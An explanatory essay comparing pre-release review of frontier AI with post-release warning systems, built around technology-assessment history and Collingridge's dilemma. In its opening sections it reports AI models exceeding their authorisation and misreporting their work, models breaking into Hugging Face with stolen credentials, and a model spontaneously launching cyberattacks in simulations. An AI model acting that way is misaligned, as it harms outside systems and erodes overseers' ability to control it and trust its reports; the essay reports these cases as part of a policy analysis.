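# Judging frontier AI before release or watching for warnings after it

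## The two approaches and the question between them

When a company finishes building an artificial intelligence (AI) model, somebody has to decide whether other people may use it without knowing everything it will do. The company's staff have tested the model, but they have not seen what the public will ask of it, what other software people will connect it to, or which businesses will come to depend on it. Whoever decides can try to work out the likely effects first and release the model only if those effects look acceptable, or release it, watch what happens and step in when something goes wrong. Legislators faced the same choice with pesticides and nuclear waste long before AI.

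OpenAI decided in September 2026 to hold back a model named GPT-6.1 Astra. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explains that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within the scope and authorisation of its tasks, and on how it reports its work to the user. Jain also said that a model that keeps strictly within its scope may give up when it hits an obstacle, which Jain called laziness. GPT-6.1 Astra did better on this than earlier models, so OpenAI had to weigh that improvement against the model's shortcomings.

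In that case, OpenAI carried out an *ex ante review*, which examines a technology's likely effects before a decision on whether to allow a step such as training, internal use or release. The other approach relies on a *warning system*, which monitors a technology in use, detects signs of harm and reports them to someone who can act.

### Two chains of steps

A review begins with a description of the technology, including who will use it and how. Reviewers use this description to predict the technology's effects, then judge how much harm is acceptable for how much benefit. Finally, someone permits the technology, refuses it or permits it on conditions. A mistake in the description affects every later stage. If reviewers test a model on its own and customers then connect it to their email and bank accounts, the reviewers will have predicted the effects of a different product from the one customers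 are using.

The people who judge a model can be different from those who permit its release. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can approve or reject that recommendation, however careful it is, and a board committee oversees the decision.

A warning system, by contrast, starts when people use the technology and something happens that leaves a signal, such as a complaint, an injury or an odd entry in a log. Someone has to interpret the signal and work out what caused it. Then someone has to decide to act, and there has to be a remedy to apply. An incident in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a company that runs a repository of AI models, went through all of these steps. Hugging Face detected an intrusion into its data processing systems. About a week later, according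 to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI announced that its own AI had broken in, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. As a remedy, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. Hugging Face had detected the signal, but explaining it and applying the remedy depended on OpenAI.

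Both approaches can make two kinds of error. A *false alarm* is action against a danger that is not real, and a *missed harm* is a failure to act against a real one. When reviewers raise a false alarm, people go without a useful product and may never learn what they lost. When reviewers miss a harm, a warning system may still detect it, but usually only after some damage or a near miss. How much damage occurs depends on the *response time*, which is the time from the start of a harm to an effective remedy, including both detection and action.

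The two approaches also overlap more than their definitions suggest, because "before" and "after" are relative to a particular step. OpenAI was testing the models that broke into Hugging Face. The intrusion was a warning about how OpenAI contained its models during testing, and it was also evidence that a reviewer could use before any later decision to release such a model. A developer that moves in small steps therefore gets warnings early enough to use in its next review, while one that releases a model straight from the laboratory to the whole public gets them at the same time as the public.

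### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that knowledge of a technology's harms and the ability to control it usually do not come at the same time. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it, but they know too little about its harmful social consequences to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, p. 19, quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). This makes it hard to choose between the approaches, because a review happens when too little is known about the harms and a warning system detects them when control is already costly and slow.

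Lack of study only partly explains the ignorance. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, attributes it to the technology itself, which can still take many forms early on and whose effects show only as people build it into products, deploy it widely and fit it into their economic and social life. Sollie, in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*, gives the example of ARPANET, the network from which the internet grew. Its designers meant it for academic and military communication among a closed group. A reviewer who knew everything about ARPANET's equipment and purpose would have had little reason to predict what the internet became.

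Collingridge's sentence describes a tendency, and each half holds more strongly in some cases than in others. Some harms are visible in a prototype, and some technologies remain easy to withdraw after years of use. Collingridge himself advised preferring decisions that people can correct easily. Whether frontier AI is a hard case therefore depends partly on facts about how much tests reveal and how quickly people come to depend on a model.

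### "Early warning" in its older sense

The founding documents of this field use the word "warning" in a different sense. In 1966 a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives published the first report to use the term *technology assessment*, meaning the organised study of a technology's wider consequences to inform public decisions. According to Hahn and Chalk's *The Technology Assessment Act of 1972* (1972), the report's examples of danger included technological unemployment, toxic pesticides, radioactive waste disposal, and invasions of liberty by electronic snooping and computer data banks. The subcommittee concluded that Congress needed an "early warning" system for both the good and bad results of technology. Three years later, a Senate speech recorded in the Congressional Record called for an "early-warning system" to prevent serious injury to people and their environment.

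These legislators wanted analysts to alert them to problems, where possible before the technology spread. A 1966 House committee document quoted by Hahn and Chalk rejects the assumption that there will be time to remove faults on a "leisurely shakedown cruise", the trial voyage on which a crew tests a new ship, and so argues against relying on use to reveal problems. The 1972 law that created the Office of Technology Assessment, an advisory body for Congress, refers instead to "early indications". Such forecasts count as review here, because a warning is a sign that comes from actual use.

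Technology assessment is also less demanding than reviewing an AI model. Hahn and Chalk insist that an assessment does not determine whether anyone should use a technology. An assessor can simply report that a consequence is uncertain, but a reviewer with a finished model and a release date has to decide whether to approve the release despite that uncertainty.

### From training to release

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. It consists of a very large set of numbers, the *weights*, and software that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer or computer code. A training program, rather than an engineer, sets the weights. It adjusts them first so that the model predicts text and other data well, and later so that it succeeds at tasks, through repeated attempts and rewards. Engineers choose the data and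 rewards but do not directly specify the resulting abilities, so a company can finish a model without knowing everything it can do. Developers call a model an *agent* when it has tools, such as a web browser, and is left to work through a task of many steps.

OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model advances from one stage to the next. During research, the company trains and tests the model in sandboxes, which are computing environments cut off from other systems. During *internal deployment*, the developer's own staff use the model for practical work before outsiders can. Staff may then give it access to the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, which increases the risk, as the Chinese technology news site IT之家 explains in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. A model can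 therefore do serious damage before it is released to customers. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, likewise told the news site Axios that keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

External deployment can come in two steps. In a *limited release*, the developer gives access to selected customers or offers the model only inside products with a narrow purpose. Business Today describes a plan to offer advanced models through enterprise, scientific and mathematical applications without giving the public their full capabilities. A *general release* opens the model to anyone who signs up or pays.

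A developer can hold a review before any of these steps, and in late 2026 Anthropic was intervening at several of them at once. On 30 November it announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models. It also moved the early training of its next model from November to January and set a 14-day waiting period before a newly trained model may do research on future models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require risk assessments for models that companies use only internally. Company policies also include evaluations during training, before deployment and after it, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organisation that evaluates AI models. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model with "High" capability in a dangerous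 field needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and a model with "Critical" capability needs them during development, whether or not the company means to release it.

The form of release matters as much as its breadth. With *hosted access*, the model runs on computers that the developer controls or rents, and users send it requests over the internet. The developer can look for misuse in those requests, block particular users, alter the model or switch it off. IT之家 reports that OpenAI has built a control that halts further output from its research workloads within 35 seconds of a stop order. Such a control works only on machines that the company runs. With *published weights*, anyone can download a copy of the model and run it elsewhere. The developer then sees little of what people do with it, users can retrain their copies to remove its refusals, and nobody can recall the copies. Developers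 who publish weights therefore have to rely mostly on review before publication, because they would have few ways to act on a later warning. Theft would put a hosted model in the same position, so Anthropic's new computing systems for protecting its weights are also relevant to release decisions.

### Capabilities, tendencies and social consequences

People who call for reviewing a model before release may want to know what it can do, what it tends to do, or what society will do with it. The evidence for each comes from a different source.

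A *capability* is something a model can do when someone tries to make it do so. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks capabilities in three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the improvement of AI by AI. OpenAI selects them by asking whether a risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (an addition to existing dangers), and "instantaneous or irremediable". The last criterion picks out harms for which a warning would come too late, so the list is in effect a judgement about which risks need review before release. But a grave danger that nobody has a good test for would fail the requirement that risks be measurable. OpenAI handles persuasion outside the framework, through rules for how its models behave, limits on political campaigning with its tools, and investigations of misuse. The investigations are its warning system for a harm that builds up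 gradually among many users.

A *tendency* is what a model does without being asked, or how it carries out a request. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra for its tendencies rather than its capabilities, saying that the model strayed from its authorisation. The UK government's AI Security Institute studied a related tendency in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released. In simulations, that model spontaneously carried out cyberattacks at significantly higher rates than two of its predecessors, according to an Agence France-Presse report, ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026). Testers can prove a capability with one success, but they need many runs to measure a tendency because it is a rate. The rate they find holds only for the situations they thought to set up.

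*Social consequences* depend on people as well as on the model. When Congress voted for the Office of Technology Assessment, Resources' *The Genie in the Bottle* observed that even the intended results of a new technology are hard to predict, and that its side effects and their second- and third-round consequences are harder still. It called a full assessment "obviously impossible" but said better anticipation was still worth the effort. No test of a computer in 1966 could have measured what data banks would do to privacy, because that depended on who would build them, what they would collect and what the law would allow.

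Collingridge's dilemma applies most strongly here, since his sentence concerns harmful *social* consequences. A tester can find out before release whether a model can write a working attack program, but cannot run a trial of how employers will reorganise their offices around the model over ten years. Even a good capability test has some of this problem, because a finding that a model can help to design a pathogen supports a prediction of harm only with further assumptions about who would get access, what else they would need and whether anyone would stop them.

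## How technology assessment tries to foresee consequences

By 1970 members of Congress were preparing a law to create an office for technology assessment, but there was no agreed method for assessing a technology. The White House's Office of Science and Technology and the MITRE Corporation, a research organisation, set out to devise one. MITRE's staff wrote a general procedure and tried it on car exhaust, industrial enzymes, sea farming, household sewage and computer networks.

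The study of computer networks is the most useful of these to follow today because readers know what happened next. It includes a diagram of ARPANET, the internet's forerunner. In *A Technology Assessment Methodology*, O'Neill (1971) says the study took six man-months and sets out the method in seven steps.

### One assessment, step by step

An assessor first decides what to cover. O'Neill thought that a study of a single topic would lack credibility and that a study of all computing would be too thin to demonstrate anything. He therefore covered the main areas briefly and studied one problem, the security and privacy of data, more closely. He limited himself to the United States and mainly to the years 1980 to 1985, which he thought were soon enough to interest politicians but left enough time to plan. He left out secret military uses and companies' confidential information.

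Next the assessor describes what the technology can do now, what it will probably do later, and which other technologies might support or replace it. This step includes forecasts of how widely the technology will spread, which O'Neill took from other people. Ruth Davis, a government computer specialist, had estimated in 1968 that only about 200 of the 40,000 computers in the United States were linked to communication lines. One projection was that the number of linked computers would grow 200-fold during the 1970s. Another was that by 1974 there would be between one and two million terminals, the devices through which people use a distant computer. For harder forecasts, O'Neill favoured scenarios and the Delphi technique, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds.

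The third step is to write down assumptions about the society that will receive the technology, since a network may affect a country at war differently from one at peace. O'Neill's headings include national goals, the economy, the law, the population and people's acceptance of change. He warned that social conditions speed up or slow down a technology, which then alters those conditions.

In the fourth step, the assessor goes through similar headings again and asks what the technology might change, and for whom. O'Neill's list covers workers who might lose their jobs, authors with copyrights, doctors whose scarce skills might reach more patients, and citizens who would have to argue their case with a computerised system. It also includes the possible "dehumanizing" of services and pressure on people to conform.

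O'Neill gathered 70 projected effects from a dozen publications, then examined privacy in more detail, using scenarios of what could go wrong when many users share a computer. He concluded that the country should expect serious abuse of citizens' rights unless somebody developed adequate safeguards.

In the last two steps, the assessor lists what a government could do, then repeats the analysis with each option in place. O'Neill considered legislation, research, public education and systems for monitoring problems. Martin Jones, who coordinated the MITRE project, explains the comparison in a later paper, *Generating Social Impact Scenarios* (1972). The assessor records who is affected, how likely and how large the effect is, when it will come and how long it will last, first without the policy and then with it. The assessor also has to consider what the policy would cost its sponsor and everyone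 else, and which institutions would obstruct it.

O'Neill ended by recommending technical and legal solutions to the privacy problem, a permanent group to continue assessing computers, and a system to monitor employment and automation. The monitoring system is a warning system. O'Neill wanted it to count the jobs computers destroyed because he could not tell from the literature how many there would be.

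The study's forecasts hold up fairly well. Privacy, employment, copyright and the treatment of people by automated systems all became subjects of real disputes. But someone who lists 70 effects will be right about many of them, and O'Neill gave the directions of change rather than the amounts. He called precise prediction impossible even five to fifteen years ahead. MITRE offered the pilot studies as demonstrations of a method and warned against basing policy on them. A legislator who read this study in 1971 would have had good reason to start work on safeguards for data banks, but would not have learned who would own the most important ones or how the owners would profit from them.

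### Effects of effects

Specialists had studied the consequences of new things before technology assessment. Economists estimated the effect of a tax on national income, and market researchers estimated the effect of a product on sales. Jones thought technology assessment was new in the number of questions it covered and, above all, in its attention to indirect effects.

Jones illustrated these with a chain of historical events that began with man-made fabrics. Clothing makers used less cotton, so American growers sold less. Unskilled Black workers in the South lost jobs in the cotton fields and moved to northern cities. Those cities spent more on welfare and ran into financial trouble, white residents left for the suburbs, Black residents gained political influence, and voters elected Black officials. Jones drew up this chain after the events had happened. He also didn't estimate how much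 each event contributed to the next, and the migration had other causes.

An assessor who looks forward has a harder job. If each of the nine events had an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the chance of the whole chain would be about 13 per cent. Even at 90 per cent a link, it would be only about 39 per cent. Most events also have more than one consequence. If every effect had three, an assessor would have 729 effects to consider at the sixth stage.

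Jones tried to make such forecasts easier to criticise. In one example, he diagrammed the consequences of raising the compulsory retirement age for US civil servants from 70 to 75, and gave every link a probability, a direction, a strength and a delay in months. Some of the consequences he listed are easy to miss. More old people would have heart attacks at work, so cities would need better emergency care. Bus makers might also have to lower the first step. A reader could reject the claim about buses and accept the one about heart attacks. But the diagram had only 11 links, and Jones thought that a realistic one might need 50, 100 or more. He also left out other influences on each event, such as the effect of prices on pension spending.

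Joseph Coates, another early practitioner, joked about the same problem. The journal article *Technology assessment* reports that he traced the successive effects of both the car and the refrigerator, and each led to divorce at the sixth stage. The article concludes that an assessment can reduce uncertainty about the future but cannot eliminate it.

### How an early-warning office became an adviser

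Emilio Daddario, a Democratic congressman from Connecticut, chaired the subcommittee that introduced the term "technology assessment" in 1966. He wanted Congress to anticipate the side effects of technology, particularly damage to the environment. Many of his colleagues complained instead that the president could call on large scientific agencies, while Congress often had to rely on the scientists who would spend the money it was voting on. Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, judges that this wish for independent advice did more than environmental concern to get the Office of Technology Assessment established.

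Daddario's original idea met strong opposition. Larry Ruff, an economist, told the subcommittee that societies are too complex for any committee to determine the effects of technology, even past technology, and that the government should charge polluters a fee instead. Other critics feared a new regulator and spoke of "technology arrestment". Daddario replied that an assessment would inform Congress, not regulate anything. His reply made the proposal easier to support but committed its backers to an office with little power of its own.

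The proposed office lost more of its independence as the bill went through Congress. The Senate Committee on Rules and Administration's *Office of Technology Assessment for the Congress* (1972) reprints a July 1971 version, under which the office would have given "early warning" of probable effects. The office's director could have started studies without asking anyone and issued subpoenas for documents. The governing board would have had four members of the public appointed by the president, four members of Congress, two heads of congressional agencies and the director. Jack Brooks, a congressman from Texas, objected that the president would in effect control such a board. The House accepted his amendment to fill it with members of Congress, then passed the bill 256 to 118.

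The Technology Assessment Act of October 1972 gave control of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to a board of six senators and six representatives, with equal numbers from each party. It required the OTA to identify the existing and probable effects of technology, establish cause and effect where possible, compare alternative methods and programmes, and point out where more research was needed. The chair of a congressional committee or the board could request a study, but the director could propose one only in consultation with the board.

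Committees asked about the bills in front of them. A Senate planning paper that Hahn and Chalk reprint had warned that the most controversial subjects would be the most urgent, the most expensive to assess and the least likely to produce results that everyone accepted. It put the typical cost of an assessment at between $100,000 and $1 million, and predicted that studies of technologies with distant effects would cost less and be more credible. Yet OTA's first study was about generic drugs, because Senator Edward Kennedy, who chaired the board, wanted to settle a dispute between drug manufacturers and government experts. The board approved it without waiting a month for its advisory council of outside experts to meet.

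OTA's directors learned to work within these limits. Russell Peterson, its second director, drew up his own list of priorities and left after about a year. John Gibbons, who took over in 1979, surveyed the committees annually to find out what they needed, and he won praise for reliable, impartial work. Kunkle concludes that OTA never came close to the broad monitoring its first advocates had in mind. Its survival depended on the committees it served, and they found answers to their own questions more useful than unrequested warnings.

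The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* counts about 750 publications from the office's two decades, including background papers and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments. Graves and Schuman (2020), in *Science, Technology, and Democracy*, report that the office had around 140 staff and a $22 million budget at its peak. A full assessment took 18 months on average, and some members of Congress complained that this was too slow for legislation.

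Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995. Critics accused it of bias and of duplicating other agencies' work, and some Republicans still resented its work on President Reagan's missile defence programme. Graves and Schuman think these reasons mattered much less than the new Republican majority's wish to make a symbolic spending cut. A witness from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued for closing OTA but called its work good and useful. The closure is therefore weak evidence that OTA foresaw consequences badly. Readers mostly praised its reports for being thorough and balanced, which doesn't show that its foresight was good. Congress later gave some of the work to its auditing agency, the Government Accountability Office, which produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019.

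### Checking old forecasts

Finding out how well people foresee technology requires comparing old forecasts with what happened. The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool did this in *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), using what people had written about the telephone's future from 1876 onwards.

Some early forecasters of the telephone did remarkably well. In 1878 Alexander Graham Bell told investors that wires would connect homes, shops and factories through a central office, and would one day connect distant cities. A year later, William Preece of the British Post Office told a parliamentary committee that Britain needed the telephone less than America did because it had plenty of messenger boys. Pool found that the good forecasters tended to understand both the technology and what customers would pay for. Bell and his associates also had an advantage over an outside reviewer because they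 could build the system they predicted.

The telephone's social effects were harder to predict, partly because some of them could work against each other. It helped businesses crowd into tall buildings, where carrying every message by lift would have been impractical, and it also helped people and firms move away from the centre. Forecasters could have found evidence for either denser or more scattered cities.

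Later researchers scored larger collections of forecasts. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Richard Albright reviewed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had predicted in 1967 were very likely to appear before the end of the century. Expert judges rated about 80 per cent of the forecasts in computing and communications as correct, but fewer than half of those in other fields. Albright linked the difference to the steady fall in the cost of computing and communications, which gave forecasters a trend to extend.

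In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Shannon Fye and colleagues tested nine features of forecasts from many published sources, including their method, their subject and how far ahead they looked. Only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Forecasts over shorter periods were more accurate, and quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, did better than qualitative ones. However, expert opinion was the best guide to whether a development would happen at all, while quantitative methods were the best guide to when. Forecasters were about as likely to expect a development too late as too early, so readers could not correct the dates by adding a few years.

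Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti judged long-range forecasts more favourably in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (2018). They scored 1990s predictions about military technology in 2020 and rated their overall accuracy as quite high. Forecasts about gathering and processing information were significantly better than those about technologies with physical effects, such as weapons. This agrees with Albright's result for computing. Kott and Perconti worked for the US Army's research laboratory, which has an interest in whether such forecasts can guide its spending. The scores also depended on judges deciding how well loosely worded predictions matched events.

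These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to predict what computers will be able to do. They help much less with predicting social consequences, such as effects on employment or privacy, because the three scoring studies mostly checked whether a technology arrived and performed as expected. Pool did look at social effects, but for only one technology and using forecasts that happened to survive in print.

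### Methods that gave up prediction

From the 1980s, some researchers stopped trying to predict a technology's consequences. They accepted Collingridge's objection that such forecasts are too unreliable to justify control, and instead tried to influence the technology while its makers were still designing it.

Dutch researchers developed *constructive technology assessment*. An assessor brings developers together with users, regulators and critics to work through possible versions of the product and the problems each might cause. The developers can then change the design before they have spent too much on it. In *The past and future of constructive technology assessment* (1997), Johan Schot and Arie Rip describe three ways of doing this on a larger scale. A government can require a level of performance that no existing product reaches, so that firms have to invent one that does. It can protect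 a small market in which people try out a new technology and learn from it. Or it can set up regular meetings between those who make a technology and those who will live with it.

Only a demand from government obliges a firm to do anything. A firm that attends a workshop can still build what it had planned. But governments can change their minds. In 1990 regulators in California ordered large carmakers to make 2 per cent of their sales in the state emission-free by 1998. They dropped that target in 1996, after the companies argued that batteries were not good enough.

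In *Real-time technology assessment* (2002), David Guston and Daniel Sarewitz proposed doing social research alongside scientific research from the start. Social researchers would study comparable past technologies, map what laboratories are working on, follow changes in public opinion and the media, and discuss possible effects with scientists and the public. This is meant to let scientists adjust their work as they learn, so no single forecast has to be right.

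The proposal became the basis for a centre for the study of nanotechnology at Arizona State University, where Guston and others called their broader approach *anticipatory governance*. It combines foresight, which means thinking through several plausible futures, with engaging the public and bringing social scientists into laboratories. In one related programme, social scientists spent weeks in laboratories asking researchers why they had made particular choices, and some of the researchers changed their procedures as a result. These changes depended on the researchers' goodwill, because the social scientists could not stop an experiment and had no say over the company that might later sell its results.

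*Responsible innovation* goes further towards a decision. In *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013), Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten ask innovators to anticipate possible effects, examine their own assumptions, include other people's views, and respond by changing course. They describe a British project on cooling the climate by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. The scientists wanted to test a delivery system by pumping water up a hose to a balloon one kilometre above the ground.

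The water posed little danger, but the research councils that funded the project set up a panel to review it before the test. The panel looked at safety and legal compliance, and at whether the team had explained its purpose, thought about later uses and found out what the public believed. It wanted more work on the last three, and the funders postponed the test. The project's leader cancelled the test in 2012, citing the lack of rules for such research and a patent application that raised a conflict of interest.

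This review did have consequences, because the reviewers advised an organisation that controlled the money and the scientists had agreed to the arrangement. A company that pays for its own research has no such funder, so it can adopt all four principles and publish a statement about them without changing its schedule. The later methods rely less on human foresight than MITRE's did, but the people who use them, like OTA, can only advise unless someone gives them authority over a budget or a permit.

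### Imagined futures and the distance ahead

Iyad Rahwan, Azim Shariff and Jean-François Bonnefon have tried to revive prediction with better evidence. In *The science fiction science method* (2025), they propose simulating a technology that does not yet exist and running controlled experiments with it. Researchers would randomly assign participants to different versions of the future and measure what they think and do in each. For example, one group could deal with a colleague who always follows an AI adviser and another with a colleague who sometimes overrules it. Researchers would then compare how much each group trusts the colleague.

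Random assignment lets researchers attribute a difference in people's responses to the feature they varied, which scenarios and Delphi surveys do not allow. But behaviour in the experiment may not resemble behaviour in the future. People may misjudge how they would feel about a device they have never owned, and their attitudes may change once their neighbours have one. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon acknowledge these threats to validity and suggest more immersive simulations and limits on the kinds of technology studied this way. Even a convincing simulation shows only how individuals react, and many social consequences depend on what firms, courts and governments do afterwards.

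In *Frontier AI Ethics* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar considers how far ahead to look when assessing AI. He observes that some critics of language models see only the familiar faults of earlier AI, while others look past current models to far more powerful ones that might threaten humanity's survival. Lazar focuses on what is distinctive about existing systems and on the most likely and important ways they will change society over the next five to ten years, using AI agents as his main example.

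When looking five to ten years ahead, an assessor can reason from systems that already exist. Language models existed when Lazar wrote, and developers were already connecting them to tools, so he could ask who would be responsible for an agent's actions without guessing at an unknown design. Agents came into wide use well within his period. But this range is reasonable only while the next systems resemble the present ones, and developers can change a model's abilities much faster than MITRE's car exhaust or sewage systems changed. The range also leaves out the most extreme dangers, if these come from systems unlike any that exist. People who worry about those dangers would answer that irreversible harm deserves study even when the forecast is poor.

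## The Collingridge dilemma and Collingridge's own answer to it

Researchers who stopped trying to predict a technology's consequences often gave David Collingridge's dilemma as their reason. Genus and Stirling found that writers on responsible innovation often cite the dilemma but engage much less with the rest of his work. Collingridge wanted decision-makers to choose technologies whose faults they could correct once they appeared. He didn't conclude that people cannot control technology, and he didn't ask for better forecasts.

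### The two halves of the argument

Collingridge began with two conditions for avoiding a technology's harmful effects. People have to know that the technology has or will have such effects, and they have to be able to change it. He thought that one or both conditions were often unmet.

*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) restates the dilemma as a formal argument in which early prediction and late reaction both fail.

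The half of the dilemma about early knowledge rests on three premises: a government should restrict a technology only if it has good grounds for expecting harm, those grounds have to come from a forecast of the technology's social consequences, and nobody can reliably forecast those consequences while the technology is new. Collingridge's example was the car in 1908. Engineers could easily have changed its design then, but he thought nobody could have anticipated its effects on the air or on social life.

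Collingridge also distrusted forecasts more generally because he thought nobody could list the possible outcomes of a new technology. He called this condition *ignorance*, to distinguish it from risk, where the possible outcomes and their probabilities are known, as in roulette. Bayesian decision theorists treat other choices in a similar way to roulette, by giving each possible outcome a probability and choosing the action with the highest expected gain. But an official who had never thought of smog could not have given it any probability.

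The early half of the dilemma assumes that a government needs good grounds to control a technology. Collingridge wrote that early knowledge is too poor to "warrant" control, but a government could still act without good grounds. It would then restrict some harmless technologies along with the harmful ones, so this half of the dilemma depends partly on how many false alarms people will accept.

The other half of the dilemma concerns technologies already in wide use. Their harms are visible, but they are hard to change for several reasons. Collingridge's best-known explanation is entrenchment, in which other technologies and people's habits adapt to the new technology until nobody can change it without changing them too. A government that wanted to replace the petrol car would also have to deal with filling stations, repair shops and towns whose residents drive to work.

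Genus and Stirling point to three further obstacles in Collingridge's work. One is competition between firms, countries or regional blocs. Rivals who all expect the same technology to win put their effort into improving it and become less willing to consider alternatives or listen to criticism.

Another is dogmatism among experts. Collingridge thought that large organisations commission much of the expert work on a technology, and that this work tends to be too optimistic and to serve their needs. A few specialists can also dominate a field. In the 1930s the findings of Kehoe, the leading authority on lead in the environment, came to determine an official limit for safe exposure, and the limit was wrong. Dogmatism can delay the discovery of a harm, which entrenchment then makes expensive to remedy.

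The last obstacle is scale. Large systems may produce things cheaply when everything goes to plan, but they are slow and expensive to correct if building them was a mistake.

### Decisions that people can correct

Collingridge started from the philosopher Karl Popper's view that all human knowledge is open to error. If nobody can prove in advance that a decision is right, a decision-maker should ask how hard it would be to recover from being wrong.

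Collingridge called a decision *corrigible* if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does little damage, which they can repair quickly and cheaply. The cost of applying the remedy is the *control cost*. When nobody knows the control cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because abandoning them wastes less of what people have already spent.

A system whose behavior is hard to predict has high *controllability* if its operator can respond to errors quickly and the system loses little performance in the meantime. Genus and Stirling read the term more broadly, to include society's ability to redirect a whole line of development in good time as well as to fix particular faults. *Flexibility* means keeping other options open. A country with several ways of generating electricity can give one up more easily than a country that depends on one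 type of power station.

A technology is *insensitive to error* if people can find and remedy a mistaken choice quickly and the mistake makes "little difference to the final pay-off". For example, a household that buys the wrong light bulb can replace it the same week for a few pounds, but one that installs the wrong heating system may have to live with it for years.

Collingridge's energy example describes how planners can lose flexibility while trying to be careful. Planners don't know how much electricity people will want, and they fear a shortage more than a surplus, so they make a generous forecast. If they rely on a few large power stations that take years to build, they also have to start building long before they know whether the forecast is right. When the new supply arrives, consumers adjust to it and use more electricity, so the forecast appears to have been correct and the planners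 make another generous one.

Collingridge called this the *hedging circle*. Planners inside it count the cost of having too little electricity but not the cost of having too much, so building more large power stations seems safest, while small local generators and energy efficiency seem riskier. Monitoring doesn't help much, because comparing demand with the forecast would show that they matched. Planners could break the circle by using electricity sources they can add quickly. A forecast that turned out too low would then be cheap to correct, and they would have less reason to build so far ahead.

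### Signs of inflexibility and a worked comparison

Collingridge also looked for signs of inflexibility that people could see before they knew what might go wrong. Genus and Stirling list long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on special infrastructure. Collingridge found these signs in nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks, large irrigation schemes in developing countries and the US space shuttle.

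With a long lead time, years pass before anyone can learn from use. If the units are large, each mistake is large too, and there are fewer chances to build the next unit differently. If capital costs are high, the owner has spent most of the money before seeing the first result. Special infrastructure, such as a plant that makes fuel for only one kind of reactor, may become useless if the reactors close.

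In an invented example, a country needs 1,000 megawatts of new generating capacity within ten years. It can build one large plant for £5 billion, which will take the whole ten years, or 20 small plants of 50 megawatts for £300 million each, finishing two at the end of every year. The small plants cost £1 billion more in total because the country gives up economies of scale.

Suppose either design has a hidden fault that appears after a year of use. Repairs and replacement electricity cost 60 per cent of the price of each affected plant, but builders can correct the design of plants they have not yet started at no extra cost.

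| | One large plant | Twenty small plants |
|---|---|---|
| Time from decision to detecting the fault | 11 years | 2 years |
| Time to correct it | 2 years | 6 months |
| Plants that need repair | 1 | 4 |
| Cost of correction | £3 billion | £0.72 billion |
| Total cost, including construction | £8 billion | £6.72 billion |

The small plants do better on all three of Collingridge's tests, and they are cheaper overall once the fault has appeared. But this depends on building them in sequence. If the country ordered all 20 at once, every plant would have the same fault, and repairs would cost £3.6 billion, more than for the large plant. Small units are corrigible only if buyers wait to see how the first few perform before ordering the rest.

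### Whether flexibility is worth its price

Croy's main objection is that corrigibility costs money and that, early in a technology's life, nobody can know how much. An engineer who could not foresee smog in 1908 could not have estimated the cost of monitoring it. Engineers also cannot spend their whole budget on finding and fixing errors, so they need a way to decide how much to spend. Collingridge accepted that ease of control is usually expensive, but Croy thinks he left decision-makers no way to judge whether to pay for it.

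In the example of the invented power plants, if there is no fault, the country has paid an extra £1 billion for flexibility it didn't need. On these figures, the small plants are the better choice only if the chance of a fault is above about 44 per cent. The planners therefore need a probability to choose between the plants, and Collingridge said they could not have one.

Collingridge gave a partial reply in 1982, when he argued that people can judge a system's flexibility from the system itself, without knowing how it will interact with the world. This is true of some features. For example, a planner knows that one plant takes ten years to build and another takes one, whatever turns out to be wrong with them. So planners can often rank options by corrigibility, but they still need some idea of how likely and how serious a mistake would be to judge what the more corrigible option is worth.

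Croy makes a similar complaint about keeping options open. Every decision closes some options and opens others, and countless options always remain. People want more *good* options, and recognising those in advance requires prediction. Speed may also matter more than flexibility, as it did in the search for a cure for AIDS. Genus and Stirling raise the same difficulty for climate change, where a preference for small steps conflicts with the need for large changes soon. Small steps can add up to a large change, but Genus and Stirling concede that the tension remains.

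Croy's own solution is to deny that people have to choose between ignorance and hindsight, since knowledge of most technologies falls somewhere in between. Nobody could predict all the effects of electric cars in 1990, but forecasters could say far more about them than anyone could have said about cars in 1908. When knowledge is very poor, Croy recommends developing several alternatives and making sure some are corrigible. As predictions improve, developers can concentrate on the best ones.

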